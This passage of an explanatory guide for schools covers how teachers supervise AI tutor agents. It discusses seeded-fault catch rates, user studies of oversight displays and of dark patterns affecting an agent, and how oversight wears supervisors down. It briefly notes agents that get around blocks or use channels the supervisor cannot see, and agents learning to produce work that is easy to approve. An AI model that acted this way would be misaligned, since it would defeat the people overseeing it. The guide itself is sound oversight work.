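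Catching every fault would raise the 7 per cent only to 9 per cent, while reducing false alarms from 10 to 2 per cent would raise it to 26 per cent. The colleague must first decide what counts as a false alarm. For example, many of the LearnLM tutors' edits for pacing or tone may have helped students even where the draft was correct. A second teacher should judge the changes without knowing who made them.

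The two rates also have to be read together, because a supervisor can catch more faults simply by rejecting more messages. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell faults from sound messages from her readiness to intervene. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0. For this teacher, d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. A colleague who catches 90 per cent of the faults but changes 30 per cent of the sound messages has the same d′. He isn't better at recognising faults, only quicker to intervene. That may be the right choice for new entries in the notes, where a missed fault spreads, but it would be tiresome for ordinary hints.

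The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults the supervisor misses. If she finds 7 real faults in a month and her catch rate is 70 per cent, there were probably about 10, so she missed about 3. This estimate works only if she recognises real faults as easily as seeded ones.

### Keeping seeded faults away from students

The safest test uses material that no student will receive. For log review, a colleague can plant faults in the reviewer's copy of the log. For live monitoring, colleagues can play the students in a practice room that appears on the teacher's screen.

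An approval gate in a real lesson is riskier, and the software has to handle each planted draft as follows:

1. It makes a faulty copy of a real draft, shows the teacher the copy and keeps the original.
2. It blocks the copy whatever she decides, including any version she has edited, since part of the error may remain.
3. It sends the original to a second person for approval, so that the student gets an answer and the teacher doesn't learn which draft was a test.
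4. It keeps the copy out of the agents' memory and the shared notes.
5. If it loses track of which draft is which, it sends neither.

The delay for students should stay within the normal limit. Nobody should plant a message from a student who seems to be in danger, because the teacher might call the emergency services or later mistake a real message for a test. An announced drill is better for those cases.

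The school should tell supervisors that it runs such tests, but not when. After each test, it should give them their results and explain the faults they missed.

### Why seeded faults can mislead

The catch rate depends heavily on which faults the tester chooses. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them with a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

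They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent, but the rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. A test that used only one defect could have suggested anything from almost no supervision to good supervision, depending on how hard the defect was.

Most participants did make some effort to check the code:

| How far the participant got | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
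| Did at least one check that the task did not require | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example could not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. A teacher has the same problem when checking a rule that average speed is the mean of two speeds. The rule gives the right answer when both parts of a journey take equal time, so she has to test it on a return trip at a different speed, where the distances are equal but the times are not.

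Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also useful, but only when compared with each participant's own usual rating.

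Seeded faults can also make the supervisor more alert than usual. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a tester who plants faults close together may measure a brief burst of attention. It would be better to keep them rare and spread them over several weeks.

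The school's logs are the best source of seeded faults. Old mistakes such as the return-trip rule have realistic wording and context, although they leave out faults that nobody has found. The tester should also report results by type. If only six of 30 faults are false rules in the notes and the teacher catches four of them, her true catch rate for that type could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent.

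### A clearer display that caught no more errors

Many developers hope that a better interface will help supervisors find mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up on the web and shows its steps as text and screenshots. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

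One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain part of this gap. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

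For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new display and linked each one to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
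| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper's averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 errors with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting good answers. Participants found errors 41 seconds faster, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. They also felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted.

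The display may have encouraged this false confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. A school should therefore be careful with a screen that marks the shared notes as "checked" when only an agent has checked them.

The study can't rule out a modest benefit, and some participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden one. But it shows why a school should measure the catch rate directly, because faster reviews and more confident reviewers would otherwise have looked like an improvement.

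### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

The agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made its own mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when somebody else tries to mislead an agent. They built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people into choices such as sharing their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching a recording, which they could let run to show approval or skip to show disagreement.

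According to the paper's text, supervision improved the results on 14 of the 16 websites, but its table shows an improvement on ten, no change on four and a decline on two. On average across the websites, participants avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising.

This looks like a success for supervision, but the comparison is with people working without an agent. To find out what supervisors add, one has to compare a supervised agent with the same agent alone. In an earlier part of the study, Operator had worked alone on the same websites. It avoided the manipulation on 11 of them and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Those five were also the hardest for the supervisors:

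| Manipulation | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A box already ticked in favour of sharing data | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question about consent | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On the other 11 websites, supervisors avoided the manipulation at least 91 per cent of the time. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from Operator. When it handed the decision to people, they often made the wrong one. Similarly, requiring the tutor agent to ask the teacher when in doubt protects students only if the teacher can judge the question.

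Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66 per cent of supervised tasks and 59 per cent of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed things as a result. In the six rooms, a teacher who follows only the tutor agent's messages could miss a false rule in the notes.

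Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people, who watched recordings instead of controlling a live agent. They often stopped the agent simply because it did something unexpected. Since every website contained a manipulation, Tang and colleagues could not measure how often participants would have stopped a sound task for the same reason.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Over time, supervising agents may make people worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

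Their argument has four steps:

1. The agent does the work while the person mostly approves it, so she gets less practice.
2. Most of the work is fine, so she starts to judge it quickly and loses track of what the agent is doing.
3. Automation bias makes her more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, especially if she sees the agent's answer before forming her own view.
4. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it learns to produce work that is easy to approve.

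If a maths teacher has been approving the agents' explanations since September and has stopped giving her own, she might no longer see immediately why 50 km/h is wrong.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to reject a dangerous command as a session went on, which fits a loss of vigilance. Automation bias is well documented in work with older kinds of automation. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who use AI for their own tasks, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI differs from supervising agents, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many faults a person catches. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training effect in the fourth step as a potential loop and give no measured case of it.

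The programming experiment offers mixed support. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, so supervisors who lose skill will probably catch less. But participants with more experience of AI agents did no worse than the others, whereas one might expect them to do worse if using agents quickly eroded people's skills. With 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested each person only once, so it can't show whether anyone's skill had declined.

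Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. The objection still has some force, because participants in the programming experiment fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results. The feedback may have helped, but the participants had also had more practice.

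Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools can help, but argue that they won't solve the problem, because tools can't prevent fatigue from long sessions and explanations can increase misplaced trust. The catch rate didn't change with the new Magentic-UI display, which supports their view of tools. They also argue that supervision will still be necessary when agents behave better, because laws require it now and users will always have conflicting needs.

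### Which remedies researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues collect a long list of remedies from research on automation, psychology and interface design. Few of them have direct evidence from people supervising AI agents:

- Making people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such measures can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. For example, a teacher could write down her own answer before she sees the agent's. Users may dislike these measures, and giving advice is a simpler task than running a class.
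- Handing some of the work back to people. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy studied how this affects the monitoring of automated systems in 1996, long before today's agents. A teacher could teach one lesson a week without AI, which would also keep up her skill.
- Asking people to review fewer actions. In Yan's experiment, this saved time but blocked no more unwanted actions.
- Training supervisors, or showing them how confident the AI is. Sterz and colleagues report that the benefits of both seem inconsistent.
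- Planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries". A missed one could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Experiments have used planted errors to measure people, but that doesn't show that regular use keeps supervisors alert.
- Tracking reviewers' behaviour, such as shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate. The times in the programming experiment make this plausible. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when more is at stake, but this is a new idea without a trial behind it.

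They also recommend breaks, shifts, and rewards for careful rather than fast review. These measures are sensible and cheap, but a school should still measure whether they raise the catch rate.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A teacher who thinks slow reviews will look conscientious can leave each draft open longer. The school should keep the results out of performance reviews and use them to change the workload and the agents.

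### A checklist for judging a supervision arrangement

The thresholds here are examples. A school should set its own before it sees the results, and use stricter ones for faults that could seriously harm a student.

| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Does one named person answer for each room at all times? | Nobody covers breaks or absences | Mute the agents until someone is available |
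| Can she stop an agent and correct the notes herself? | She has to ask the supplier | Give her the controls before the next lesson |
| Does she catch the faults that matter? | She misses more than three in ten, or most faults of one type | Find out whether time, skill or information is lacking |
| Does she leave sound messages alone? | She wrongly changes more than one in ten | Agree on examples of good and bad messages |
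| Does she act soon enough? | Students read a fault before she opens the room | Reduce the number of rooms or hold that kind of message |
| Does the correction reach everyone? | The false rule returns, or students still believe it | Trace every copy and teach the point again |
| Does she stay alert? | Reviews get shorter while the messages stay as difficult | Shorten her shifts and rotate the work |
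| Does she keep her own skill? | She can no longer solve the exercises unaided | Give her regular lessons without AI |
| Has the system changed since the last test? | The school has added a new model, tool or subject | Test the agents and the supervisor again |

The number of faults that get past the supervisor shows how urgent the problem is. If the agents send N messages a week, it is

Np(1 − h)

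If 1 per cent of 1,000 weekly messages have real faults and supervisors catch 70 per cent of those faults, three a week get through. If the school will accept only one, it can raise the catch rate to 90 per cent, cut the number of faults by two-thirds, or do some of each.

Adding staff is the right response when a supervisor catches faults in a quiet hour but misses them in a busy one. If she misses the same faults even with plenty of time, she needs training or a colleague who knows the subject better. A second reviewer with the same weaknesses is of limited help. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and a reviewer has a 75 per cent chance of catching each easy fault and an 8 per cent chance of catching each hard one. One reviewer catches about 42 per cent of all the faults. Two catch about 55 per cent, but still miss about 85 per cent of the hard ones.

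The agents' error rate alone does not show how many staff the school needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

Reducing the agents' freedom is better when faults are too frequent, too hard to recognise or too quick to spread. The school could stop the note-taking agent from adding rules, limit the tutor agent to hints, or remove the peer agent. Sending more messages to the teacher is a poor alternative if she is already busy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking reviewers to judge too many actions can reduce safety.

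The school should switch the agents off at once if:

- nobody with the power to intervene is available
- the stop control or the log does not work
- a seeded fault has reached students, or a serious fault is spreading and nobody can find its source
- the agents get around a block or keep using a channel that the supervisor cannot see
- a student at risk has written to an agent and the alert did not reach anyone

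The school should also switch the agents off if the supervisor still misses too many serious faults after the school has added staff and limited the agents. Before turning them on again, it should fix the cause and repeat the part of the test that failed. Before the term begins, the teacher should prepare a lesson that works without the agents in case they are switched off.
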